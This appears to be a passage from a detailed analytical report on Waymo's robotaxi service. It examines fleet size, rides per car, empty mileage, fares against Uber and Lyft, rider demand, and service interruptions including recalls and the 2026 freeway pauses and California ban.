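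Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi rival Waymo confirms massive fleet expansion in Bay Area* reports 1,087 Waymo cars in California in March 2025, some of them test vehicles. The count of 1,429 from later that year presumably includes test vehicles too. The Bloomberg table that Herger reproduces lists more than 1,200 taxis in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles for September 2026. Gazetteer SF also attributes the San Francisco figure to Waymo.

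| Date of rides | Cars | What the count includes | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 320 | Identifiers in trip filings, a minimum | 14 at most |
| March 2025 | 1,087 | Taxis and test cars | 21 |
| August to October 2025 | 1,429 | Probably taxis and test cars | 20 to 27 |
| September 2026 | 2,100 | Taxis, a minimum | 24 at most |

California's cars evidently became busier between spring 2024 and spring 2025, as cars seem to have done nationally. Average rides per car rose by at least 45%, and probably by more, because the first count of cars is likely to be too low and the second includes cars that weren't carrying passengers. After that there is no clear trend. The range for autumn 2025 is wide because the date of the 1,429-car count is uncertain and California's rides rose 38% between August and October.

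The California counts also help show what share of driverless-capable cars were in service. Of the 1,087 cars in March 2025, 762 were in San Francisco, and two months later Waymo said more than 600 were operating there. That is at least 79% of the San Francisco cars, close to the 82% that the two national counts for November 2025 imply.

Waymo's public minimums can be far below the actual numbers. In March 2025 it told the Examiner it had "over 300" cars in service around San Francisco. If even half of California's rides that month were in San Francisco, 300 cars would have had to average 38 rides a day each.

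### Shorter waits between rides

Waymo must report to the CPUC how long its cars wait between the end of one passenger trip and the start of the next. The average wait fell from 38 minutes in May 2024 to 18 minutes in March 2026, calculated by dividing Platform Aeronaut's monthly waiting hours by the number of trips.

| Month | Average wait between rides | Miles with a passenger, per trip | Miles driving to the pickup, per trip | Miles with no ride assigned, per trip | Share of miles with a passenger |
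|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 41 min | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 51% |
| May 2024 | 38 min | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 44% |
| October 2024 | 28 min | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 53% |
| February 2025 | 27 min | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 50% |
| May 2025 | 18 min | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 56% |
| December 2025 | 19 min | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 57% |
| March 2026 | 18 min | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 58% |

The wait fell only until May 2025. Over the next ten months, California's weekly rides rose by more than half, but the wait got no shorter. This supports the national picture, in which rides per car rose early and a long period of growth, mostly from new cars, followed.

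Cars spend less time empty between passengers when ride requests become denser. A taxi service always needs some idle cars spread across its service area so that one can reach each rider quickly. The number it needs depends mainly on the size of the area and only indirectly on the number of rides, so if rides double in the same streets, the company doesn't need twice as many idle cars.

According to CPUC data, Waymo's cars in California spent 90,342 hours waiting in May 2024. The month had 744 hours, so that idle pool averaged about 121 cars. In March 2026 it averaged about 553. The pool grew 4.6-fold while rides grew 9.5-fold, so the cars' waiting time per ride fell by about half.

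The number of idle cars also affects how far a car drives to each pickup. If idle cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1 ÷ (2 × √d), where d is the number of idle cars per square mile. The average is half a mile with one idle car per square mile and a quarter of a mile with four. Each additional idle car shortens the distance by less than the one before.

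This model roughly predicts the change in pickup distance in California. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Waymo's service area grew from 134 to 250 square miles, and the number of idle cars per square mile fell from about 1.6 to 1.4. The model predicts that pickups would be about 9% farther away. In the filings, the average drive to a pickup rose 14%, from 0.87 to 0.99 miles. Actual drives are longer than the straight-line distances in the model because cars must follow streets and the nearest one may be facing the wrong way.

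Cars can spend less time waiting because demand is denser, or because the company has too few cars and customers have to queue. The CPUC's waiting figures don't distinguish between these causes, so a drop in cars' waiting time doesn't necessarily mean the service is more efficient.

Shorter waits between rides explain only part of the gain in rides per car. Counting all 24 hours of a car's day, the time per ride fell from 136 minutes at 10.6 rides a day to 75 minutes at 19.3. That is a drop of 61 minutes, but the wait between rides in California fell by only 20. Trips became longer, so time with passengers can't explain the rest. Waymo's cars must also have spent less of the day out of service, whether charging, being cleaned, parked at a depot or testing software. This calculation combines national rides per car with California's waits, but California's own vehicle counts support the same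 conclusion. There, the time per ride fell by about half an hour between May 2024 and March 2025, while the wait fell by 12 minutes.

### Empty miles and longer trips

Abdelhalim added up the CPUC filings from August 2023 to December 2025 in the most complete study of Waymo's mileage. In that time, Waymo's cars drove 86.3 million miles in California over nearly 14 million trips, with a passenger aboard for 53.6% of the distance. That share was 36% in the first month of commercial service, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025.

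Abdelhalim attributes shorter waits and a declining share of pickup driving to a larger fleet and more riders, which let Waymo spread its cars more evenly. He found no clear trend in the miles that cars drove with no ride assigned. In Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026), he adds that a bigger fleet puts more empty cars on the road, which "cancels some of those benefits". The article gives 28 minutes as the average wait in 2023, but in the study that is the average for all 29 months. The wait in December 2023 was about 37 minutes, so waits fell by more than the article implies.

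The average distance cars drove to each pickup fell from 1.1 miles in December 2023 to 0.75 in February 2025, then rose again as Waymo extended its territory. By March 2026 it was 0.99 miles, slightly more than in May 2024.

The share of Waymo's California miles driven with a passenger rose from 44% in May 2024 to 58% in March 2026. There are two reasons to think efficiency improved less than this increase suggests.

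First, May 2024 was an unusually poor month. The empty share had been 51% in March 2024, before miles with no ride assigned nearly tripled in two months. Waymo had just begun charging for rides in Los Angeles, and it probably had to spread cars across a large new area before it had many riders there. The improvement is 7 percentage points if measured from March 2024, instead of 14 from May. The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* cites a fall in the empty share from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025.

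The second reason is that the average trip grew from 2.8 to 3.9 miles. Empty miles per trip also fell, from 3.5 to 2.8, but that alone would have raised the passenger share only from 44% to 50%. Longer trips account for the other 8 points. Abdelhalim attributes the longer trips to expansion into less dense suburbs and to freeway service, though the average was already 3.6 miles in August 2025, before the public could ride on freeways.

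A longer trip improves the mileage figures but occupies the car for longer, which makes it harder to give many rides a day. Waymo's cars in California drove 6.3 miles for each ride in May 2024 and 6.7 in March 2026, counting both empty and occupied driving. Since the miles per ride didn't fall, the additional rides per car came from cars driving farther each day, about twice as far if the national rides per car are combined with California's miles per ride.

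Trips in California got longer, so the growth in rides per car understates the growth in how far each car carried passengers. If trips lengthened similarly elsewhere, the average Waymo carried passengers about two and a half times as far each day in March 2026 as in May 2024.

### How Uber and Lyft compare

David Zipper, a transportation writer, told Streetsblog California that industry insiders had assured him robotaxis would cut empty driving to very low levels. A company that controls every car can, in principle, send each one where the next request is likely. Based on the available figures for Uber and Lyft, Waymo seems to have only matched them on empty driving so far.

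The closest comparison is with Uber and Lyft in September 2018. *Estimated TNC Share of VMT in Six US Metropolitan Regions* (Balding, Whinery and colleagues, 2019), which the two companies commissioned, used mileage they supplied to estimate that cars had a passenger aboard for 54% to 62% of their miles across the six regions. The low figure assumes that no drivers ran both apps at once and the high figure that all did, which matters because both companies would count the same miles of waiting. For the San Francisco and Los Angeles regions together, the range is 56% to 64%, which includes Waymo's 58% in March 2026.

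Driving to pickups made up about 15% of Waymo's California mileage in March 2026, compared with 9% to 10% for Uber and Lyft. Waymo had far fewer cars in these regions, so the nearest one was usually farther away. Waymo's cars drove 27% of their miles with no ride assigned, compared with 28% to 37% for Uber and Lyft.

The comparison slightly favors Uber and Lyft, because a driver who commutes into the city with the app off adds no miles to their totals, while a Waymo's drive from its depot counts. Abdelhalim also notes that human drivers start the day at homes scattered across the region, so their cars are already spread out, but Waymo has to drive its cars into position empty.

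More recent figures for human drivers vary widely. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) uses the complete records that Toronto requires of every ride-hailing company, with the overlap between apps removed. In 2025 drivers covered about a third of their distance without a passenger, a clearly smaller share than Waymo's cars did in California. But they had no passenger for nearly 48% of their hours on the apps, up from 36% in 2022. A driver who parks between requests adds empty time but no empty miles.

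Drivers Union's *Empty Miles* (2026) puts the empty share for Uber drivers in Washington State at 55% in 2024, up from 38% in 2019. That is worse than Waymo's share, but the evidence is weaker because the figures come from 212 drivers who shared their records, and the union wants Uber and Lyft to stop adding drivers. The union's explanation is still relevant to Waymo. In King County, which includes Seattle, the number of licensed drivers was growing nearly seven times as fast as trips, so each driver spent longer looking for a passenger.

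A Waymo gives many more rides per day than a human driver. In May 2025 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the average Waymo in Austin was "busier than 99%" of human-driven cars there, according to Automotive Dive. Slashdot's *Uber Says Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Outperforming 99% of Human Drivers in Austin* says the measure was completed trips per day, for a fleet of about 100 cars. A Waymo can work most of the day and night, while many Uber drivers work for a few hours. The comparison shows the benefit of not needing a driver, but not that a Waymo gives more rides per hour on the road.

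### The reversal in the third quarter of 2026

After March 2026, California's empty share fell a little further, to 41.1% in the second quarter, then jumped to 47.9% in the third. Hubbard found that in the third quarter Waymo drove 18% more miles in the state than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Miles with no ride assigned rose by half.

The change was larger per ride than as a percentage of miles. Waymo's cars drove about 3.9 empty miles for each ride in the third quarter, up from 2.7 in the second quarter and 3.5 in May 2024. The share of miles driven with passengers stayed above its 2024 level only because the average trip was much longer.

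Hubbard offers three possible causes. Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, its cars may have been driving in new territory to prepare for expansion, or they may have been poorly distributed while freeway service was resuming. The first has the most direct support, because California averaged only about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, 9% below June, while Waymo kept adding cars. But the CPUC approved a much larger service area in mid-August, and driving to prepare for service there would also appear as miles with no ride assigned, so the first two causes can't be distinguished using Hubbard's quarterly mileage.

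Besides using electricity and wearing out the cars, empty driving also adds to the need for remote assistance. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the total number of stops rose with mileage even as rides fell.

Nationally, rides per car may have fallen too. In November 2026 Waymo reported more than 500,000 weekly rides, and its recall covered 4,488 driverless cars. Exactly 500,000 rides would mean 16 per car per day, down from 19 in March. To match the March average, Waymo would have needed about 606,000 rides a week.

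## Prices, pickup times and rider demand

In 2024 and 2025, the number of cars limited Waymo's ride count more than rider demand did. In spring 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, yet Waymo found riders for nearly all the cars it added that year. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Fares rose in early spring while California's ride growth was slow, and in the summer the cars drove many more miles empty.

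A shortage of cars should cause long pickup times, high fares and waiting lists, while a shortage of riders should cause falling fares and idle cars. But Waymo sets its own fares, so it can raise them until the queue disappears or cut them until the idle cars are busy, which makes these signs hard to see. A better test is what happens to fares when Waymo adds cars. If the new cars fill up at the old fare, there was already unmet demand.

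### Fares in San Francisco

The main price comparisons come from Obi, whose app compares fares and pickup times across several ride-hailing services. Obi based its first study on nearly 90,000 rides in San Francisco in April 2025. For the second, according to TechCrunch, it simulated more than 94,000 requests in the Bay Area between November 27, 2025 and January 1, 2026. For the third, Obi used its customers' searches from March 1 to April 14, 2026, and published the percentage change in each company's average fare since December (Obi, 2026). The last row of the table shows the December averages adjusted by those percentages.

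| Period | Waymo | Uber | Lyft | Waymo above Uber | Waymo above Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $20.43 | $15.58 | $14.44 | $4.85 (31%) | $5.99 (41%) |
| Nov. 27, 2025 to Jan. 1, 2026 | $19.69 | $17.47 | $15.47 | $2.22 (13%) | $4.22 (27%) |
| March 1 to April 14, 2026 | About $23.20 | About $18.30 | About $17.30 | About $4.90 (27%) | About $5.90 (34%) |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell by more than half during 2025, then returned to almost exactly its earlier dollar amount. The gap had narrowed mainly because Uber's average fare rose $1.89, while Waymo's fell 74 cents. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, told TechCrunch that the novelty was wearing off in the Bay Area and that Waymo would probably have to keep pricing more competitively, but within three months Waymo's average fare had risen 18%.

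The three rounds aren't strictly comparable. The second included the South Bay as well as San Francisco and fell in the holiday season, and the third relied on whatever trips Obi's customers looked up. All three measure quoted prices, not what passengers paid. A table from the investment firm Social Capital gives nearly the same averages for May 2026 ($23.24, $18.32 and $17.29), but they match Obi's percentages so closely that they may come from the same data. The table also gives prices per mile of $9.58 for Waymo, $6.88 for Uber and $6.41 for Lyft. The per-mile gap is wider partly because Uber and Lyft have more of the long trips, which cost less per mile.

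Tesla charged much less than any of them, an average of $8.17 in the second study, though its cars still had an employee in the driver's seat. It had only about 156 cars in the area, too few to have taken many of Waymo's passengers, and customers waited more than 15 minutes on average.

### What a higher fare does when the fleet is fixed

Waymo quotes a fare before the passenger books, and the fare rises when demand is high. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Tesla was the only one of four services whose fares showed no such surges.

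Surge pricing can increase the number of Uber rides because higher fares bring out more drivers, even though they put off some passengers. Waymo can only use the cars in its own fleet. At busy times it can return a few to service from charging or cleaning, but beyond that, higher fares only affect which passengers get rides. The fleet therefore limits the number of rides at those times, and extra demand raises fares instead.

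In June 2026, Waymo introduced a $30-a-month priority membership, which rations cars in a similar way. In *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, Miller (2026) thought customers got little for the money. Priority is worth paying for only when there is a queue, so the offer suggests Waymo still expected queues at busy times.

### Pickup times and unfulfilled requests

In April 2025 Waymo's average pickup time in San Francisco was 4.28 minutes, longer than Uber's or Lyft's. Obi attributed this to strong demand and fewer available cars. In the second study Waymo's average was 5.74 minutes, compared with 5.14 for Lyft and 3.15 for Uber.

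Pickup times that short don't suggest a severe shortage of cars, at least for people who were willing to pay the fare. The increase of a minute and a half is hard to interpret. California's weekly rides had grown by 57% in the meantime, which could have left fewer free cars nearby, but the second study also included suburbs where cars were farther apart.

Waymo fulfilled 95.9% of ride requests in California in the first quarter of 2025, 95.0% in the second, 95.3% in the third and 95.5% in the fourth, according to Robotaxi Tracker's count from CPUC filings. Customers made 3.9 million requests in the fourth quarter, and Waymo did not fulfill about 175,000 of them, or 13,000 a week. Fulfilling them all would have raised its California ride count by only about 5%.

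The 5% rate of unfulfilled requests is better evidence about reliability than about unmet demand. It excludes anyone who sees a 20-minute wait or a $35 fare and books an Uber without making a request, as well as anyone on a waiting list or outside the service area. It may also include people who changed their minds while a car was on its way. Requests rose 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and the share that Waymo fulfilled didn't fall, so the company had enough cars for the customers who accepted its price and wait.

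### Waymo's share of ride-hailing

Estimates of Waymo's share in San Francisco come from firms that track samples of consumer spending. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) uses credit card data. In that data, Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending in the city rose from about 1% in the summer of 2023 to more than 14% in the first two weeks of January 2025. Uber's share fell from 63% at the end of 2023 to less than 55%, and Lyft's from 35% to 31%.

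YipitData, which collects emailed receipts from a panel of more than a million US accounts, gives a much higher estimate. A chart of YipitData's estimates by the investment firm BOND shows Waymo's share of gross bookings (what customers pay before the company deducts its costs) rising from zero in August 2023 to 27% in April 2025. That put Waymo ahead of Lyft and behind Uber, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025).

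Growth explains only a small part of the difference between 14% and 27%. California's weekly rides rose by about 46% between January and April 2025, which would have raised a 14% share to around 19% if the rest of the market had stayed the same size. The area covered probably explains much of the rest, because YipitData counted only the zone where Waymo operated. A broader definition of the San Francisco market would include airport trips and other journeys that Waymo couldn't make at the time. In November 2025, *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025) suggested that Waymo's share might be more than a fifth, but it didn't define the market in a comparable way.

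Both firms measure spending rather than rides, which overstates the ride share of a company with higher fares. At the average fares Obi found in April 2025, 27% of bookings would be about 21% or 22% of rides. That is still a large share for a service that had charged passengers in the city for less than two years. Most of these estimates cover San Francisco, where Waymo was strongest, so they don't represent Los Angeles or Phoenix.

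Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026 equal about 0.2% of Uber's weekly trips worldwide. Uber reported about 3.5 billion trips, including food deliveries, for the third quarter of 2025, or some 266 million a week. But the worldwide total is a poor guide to how much room Waymo has to grow, because Waymo's cars can compete only inside their service areas, and they already had a large part of the market in the San Francisco zone.

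### Do Waymo rides replace Uber and Lyft trips?

If Waymo's passengers mostly come from Uber and Lyft, its rides in a city can't grow much beyond the existing ride-hailing market. If many of its rides are trips that people would otherwise have made by car, by bus or not at all, its rides could grow further.

Earnest's card data suggest that Waymo rides replaced some Uber rides. Uber customers who later tried Waymo spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first paid Waymo ride and $174 in the fourth quarter after it, about 8% less. Their Uber spending had been rising before that first ride. But Earnest gives no comparable figure for Uber customers who never tried Waymo.

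YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix, 268 of whom first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 and 9,493 of whom never used it. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among the Waymo adopters and 13.2% among the others. The adopters' combined Uber, Lyft and Waymo rides rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the other group's total fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

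If the adopters' total rides had fallen at the same rate as everyone else's, they would have taken about 20 each in the first half of 2026, five fewer than they did. This suggests that most of their Waymo rides were additional. But the adopters chose to try Waymo, and some may have done so because they needed more rides that year, perhaps after moving or selling a car. They had also taken 72% more Uber trips than the other group to begin with, and YipitData warns that the results are associations. The study is still a useful check on Earnest's because it shows that Uber use can fall by 13% among people who never rode in a Waymo.

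Evidence from drivers is also inconclusive. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data firm Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles had been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Losing passengers to Waymo could explain this, but so could more drivers competing for the same trips. *The economics of self-driving taxis* concludes that Waymo has raised total demand for taxis in San Francisco. This is compatible with the Gridwise finding, because Waymo could have raised total demand and still taken business from Uber.

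### Who rides, and why

Waymo's early demand in San Francisco came from the same kinds of places as demand for Uber and Lyft. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* used statistical models of trips from September 2023 to August 2024. It found more trips in census tracts that were walkable, had many jobs and mixed homes with businesses, and fewer in disadvantaged areas. Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco for most of those months, so the pattern partly reflects which riders it had admitted.

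The usual party is small. Abdelhalim found an average of about 1.4 passengers per trip in California throughout the 29 months of that study.

Greifenstein, Nordhoff and colleagues (2026) studied why people ride in *Riding into the Future: What Drives the Use of Robotaxis in San Francisco?* Abdelhalim cites the paper as evidence that individuals are interested but broader social acceptance lags behind. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, is more encouraging for Waymo. In it, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. However, people can approve of robotaxis without ever paying for a ride.

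Safety comes up in most of the surveys. In InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*, 773 consumers in five cities with robotaxi service rated their satisfaction at 8.53 out of 10, and 78% picked "safe" as part of their ideal service. The ratings also cover Waymo's competitors, because one of the five cities is Las Vegas. Residents in general were much less confident in a Los Angeles County survey covered by LAist, where 9% felt safe using a robotaxi, 12% using a ride-hailing app and 27% driving themselves. A researcher on that survey also blamed low use on Waymo's limited coverage, which included no major airport there and left out most of the county.

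Obi's surveys are harder to rely on. The first covered more than 500 riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and 70% of those who had tried Waymo preferred it to a car with a driver. The second covered about 2,000 people in four states. Over half of those who had ridden in a self-driving car said it was a Tesla robotaxi, which is hard to believe given how few Tesla robotaxis there were. Many may have been thinking of a friend's Tesla with driver assistance on.

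Earnest found that more than 33% of Waymo's customers were still returning 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. Those Waymo customers must have started around the end of 2021, before Waymo could charge for rides in San Francisco. People who sought out a driverless taxi that early were probably keener on it than the hundreds of thousands who came later.

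Most potential riders have yet to try a self-driving vehicle. Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University report that about one in fourteen of the 8,567 US adults surveyed in February and March 2026 had ridden in one. Most of the others lived where no such service existed, so their inexperience doesn't show whether Waymo was running out of riders in San Francisco.

### Cars or riders, 2024 to 2025

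The long waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles are the clearest sign of a shortage in 2024. Signing up was free, so the lists overstate how many regular customers Waymo turned away. But after Waymo dropped the lists, its cars soon had less time between rides.

The fare data strengthen the case for 2025. Between April and December, Waymo's fleet grew by between 56% and 73%, and its weekly rides grew by 80% if the press figure for December is right. Its average fare in Obi's Bay Area comparison fell by less than 4%. Waymo could hardly have sold that many more rides at nearly the same price if it had been short of customers in April. It did have some help, because Uber's fares rose by 12% and Lyft's by 7%, which made Waymo look like a better deal.

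Cohen (2025), in *It's Waymo's world. We're all just riding in it*, attributed more of the growth to changing habits, arguing that people in Waymo's existing markets had come to embrace the service. The main evidence was an acceleration in California, where monthly rides rose about 2% in both January and February 2025 and then 27% in March. Most of that jump occurred because February is three days shorter than January and March. Rides per week rose about 13% in February and 14% in March. The public may well have been getting used to driverless cars, but the March figures don't show it.

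### Cars or riders in 2026

The slowdown in California in early 2026 doesn't look like a simple shortage of riders. If riders had been scarce, fares should have fallen and cars should have waited longer between trips, but fares rose 18% between December and early spring, and cars' average wait between rides barely changed. The fare increase may have slowed growth. Waymo had become more expensive relative to Uber and Lyft, and some people who would have paid December's price presumably went elsewhere. Anburajan described Waymo as testing "a more premium pricing model". A company with plenty of willing customers can afford such a test, though it sells fewer rides during it.

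The evidence of a shortage of riders was stronger by summer, because California's rides fell while the fleet and its empty miles grew. But some of the empty driving may have been preparation for expansion, and the pause in freeway service may have reduced rides by making Waymo less useful for long trips. A fall in fares over the same months would be further evidence of weaker demand for the ordinary service, but Obi's comparison stops in April.

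In September Waymo began offering a credit to Bay Area customers who combine a Waymo ride with public transit and pay by Visa card, according to its *Introducing transit rewards* (2026). Dow (2026), in *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back when pairing a ride*, reports that the credit is $2.85, which is about 12% of the average San Francisco fare that spring. The credit can't explain why California's ride count reached a record that month, because Waymo announced the program on September 22 and offered it to employees first.

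## Freeway service, recalls and other interruptions

Waymo cut back its service five times between June 2025 and November 2026. The first, during protests in Los Angeles, clearly lowered its ride count for about two months. The freeway pause that began in May 2026 probably lowered it too, but by much less. The San Francisco power outage and the recalls over school buses and flooded roads had no detectable effect on the monthly or quarterly data.

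| Interruption | Date | What Waymo stopped | California's weekly rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles protests | June 2025 | Los Angeles and part of San Francisco | Down 31% from May to June |
| San Francisco power cut | December 20–21, 2025 | San Francisco, overnight | Down 4% from November to December, mostly for other reasons |
| Flooding | May 2026 | Atlanta and San Antonio | Not affected |
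| First freeway pause | May 19 to late July 2026 | Freeway rides in four markets | Down 5% from April to June |
| Second freeway pause | November 2026 | Freeway rides in five markets | No data yet |

### Los Angeles in June 2025

In June 2025, protests over federal immigration raids led Waymo to suspend service in Los Angeles and part of San Francisco. Waymo's California trips fell from 875,592 in May to 583,262 in June, or from 197,700 a week to 136,100, according to Platform Aeronaut. At May's daily rate, Waymo would have given about 264,000 more rides in June and 97,000 more in July, which together equal 2.4% of its national total for the year.

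A closure of Los Angeles alone cannot explain the whole loss. If the city supplied two-fifths of California's rides, it had about 11,300 a day in May. Waymo had presumably resumed carrying passengers there by June 18, when it enlarged its Los Angeles service area. Even a complete closure for the first 17 days of June would have removed only about 192,000 rides. The other 72,000 lost rides must have come from San Francisco or from a slow restart.

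Rides fell mainly because fewer cars were on the road. The average number of idle cars fell from 361 to 259, while the cars' average wait between rides rose only from 18.4 to 19.2 minutes. That wait would have risen much more if Waymo had kept all its cars out and fewer people had requested rides. The cause is less clear in July, when rides were still 11% below May's rate and idle cars 8% below. Waymo may have been holding cars back, or it may have parked some because fewer people were requesting rides.

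California's weekly rides returned to their May level in August, but without the suspension they would probably have grown over the summer. The state had added about 13,400 weekly rides a month in the six months to May. At that pace, it would have had 251,000 a week in September and 265,000 in October. It actually had 237,000 in September and 275,000 in October, so Waymo lost some rides to the suspension but had made up the missed growth by October.

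### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The CPUC asked Waymo why its cars were stopping in traffic lanes and intersections, and Waymo (2026) explained what had happened in a filing.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits until somebody answers. The cars handled the dark signals for the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 PM, requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and called its cars back or parked them. Service resumed the next day, except in the few areas still without power.

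At some point between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops unrelated to dark signals, and Waymo has argued that nobody can be sure the car needed help in every case.

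California's weekly rides fell by 13,300 that December, which meant about 59,000 fewer trips over the month than at November's rate. The power cut can explain only a small part of this drop. Waymo gave perhaps 24,000 rides a day in San Francisco and lost one evening of service, probably about 10,000 rides.

The evening showed that a larger fleet needs a way to handle many simultaneous requests for help from its cars. Waymo had enough cars and, on a Saturday night, presumably enough customers, but too few people to respond when hundreds of cars met the same problem at once. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer.

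### School buses and flooded roads

Waymo can recall its software without taking any cars off the road, because it can install the new version itself, sometimes before it files the recall.

Waymo filed a recall on December 10, 2025 over how its cars behaved around school buses. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm would set off again before the bus had finished loading or unloading. Waymo had completed a software update to fix this on November 17, and every affected car had the update by the time the company filed the recall.

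Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while students were traveling to and from school. On November 24, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that the district told Reuters Waymo had refused, and that at least five of the incidents came after Waymo had announced a fix. If Waymo had agreed, Austin would have lost service for part of every school day. Instead, driverless mileage in Austin rose by about a third in the following quarter.

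The flood recall of May 2026 concerned cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. According to NHTSA, Waymo had no final remedy at the time. As a stopgap, it had updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, and all affected cars had those changes by April 20. TechCrunch's *Waymo halts freeway rides after robotaxis struggle in construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo still paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio in May because of flooding.

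Atlanta probably had between 22,000 and 25,000 weekly rides that spring, so a full week's closure would have removed about 5% of one week's national total. The city's driverless mileage still rose from roughly 2.5 million miles in the first quarter to 3.2 million in the second, so the pause was too short to show in the quarterly figures. The effect in San Antonio may have lasted longer, and flooding could be one reason the invitation stage there lasted until October.

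### The federal investigations

Federal investigators have been examining how Waymo's cars behave near schools since October 2025, but none of their inquiries has restricted its service so far. NHTSA opened the first after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The agency thought other incidents were likely because the cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo responded in December by announcing the recall. It said in a statement that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" and that the November update had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

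Two more inquiries began early in 2026. NHTSA opened one after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23. In the other, the National Transportation Safety Board, which determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes, is examining the Austin bus incidents. These include one on January 12 and another on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route, both well after the recall.

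On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the school bus fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The update therefore probably didn't solve the problem, but it may still have helped. The period after it was longer and Waymo had more cars on the road, so the rate of incidents per mile may have fallen. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

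### Freeway service from opening to halt

Freeways make longer taxi trips practical. A 12-mile trip takes 36 minutes at an average of 20 miles an hour and about 14 minutes at 50, and many people would take it only at the faster speed. Briefs' *Waymo Just Pulled Its Robotaxis Off Freeways In Four Major Cities* (2026) describes journeys along the San Francisco Peninsula that had taken an hour on surface streets, and says freeways opened up trips to airports. The Miami Herald also calls freeways and airports important to Waymo's expansion.

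Freeway service could increase or decrease the number of rides. A faster trip frees the car sooner for its next passenger, but freeways also attract longer trips, which keep the car busy longer.

Waymo opened freeways to paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that passengers had to select a freeway preference in the app, which then determined whether a freeway route was worthwhile. Waymo later extended freeway service to Miami.

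Waymo told NHTSA that in Phoenix, one car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time pausing it in all four freeway markets.

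The remedy was new software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake. It installed the update from June 16 to June 29.

Sources disagree about when freeway service came back. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29. Hubbard also dates the return to the end of July and says access came back gradually. Waymo may have started in June with cars that carried no paying passengers.

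The fix had failed by early November. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the vehicles behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

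California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 and made the order public on November 17. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), a department spokesperson said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It said it had restricted its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By then five of its 13 operating areas had freeway service, with Austin the fifth (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

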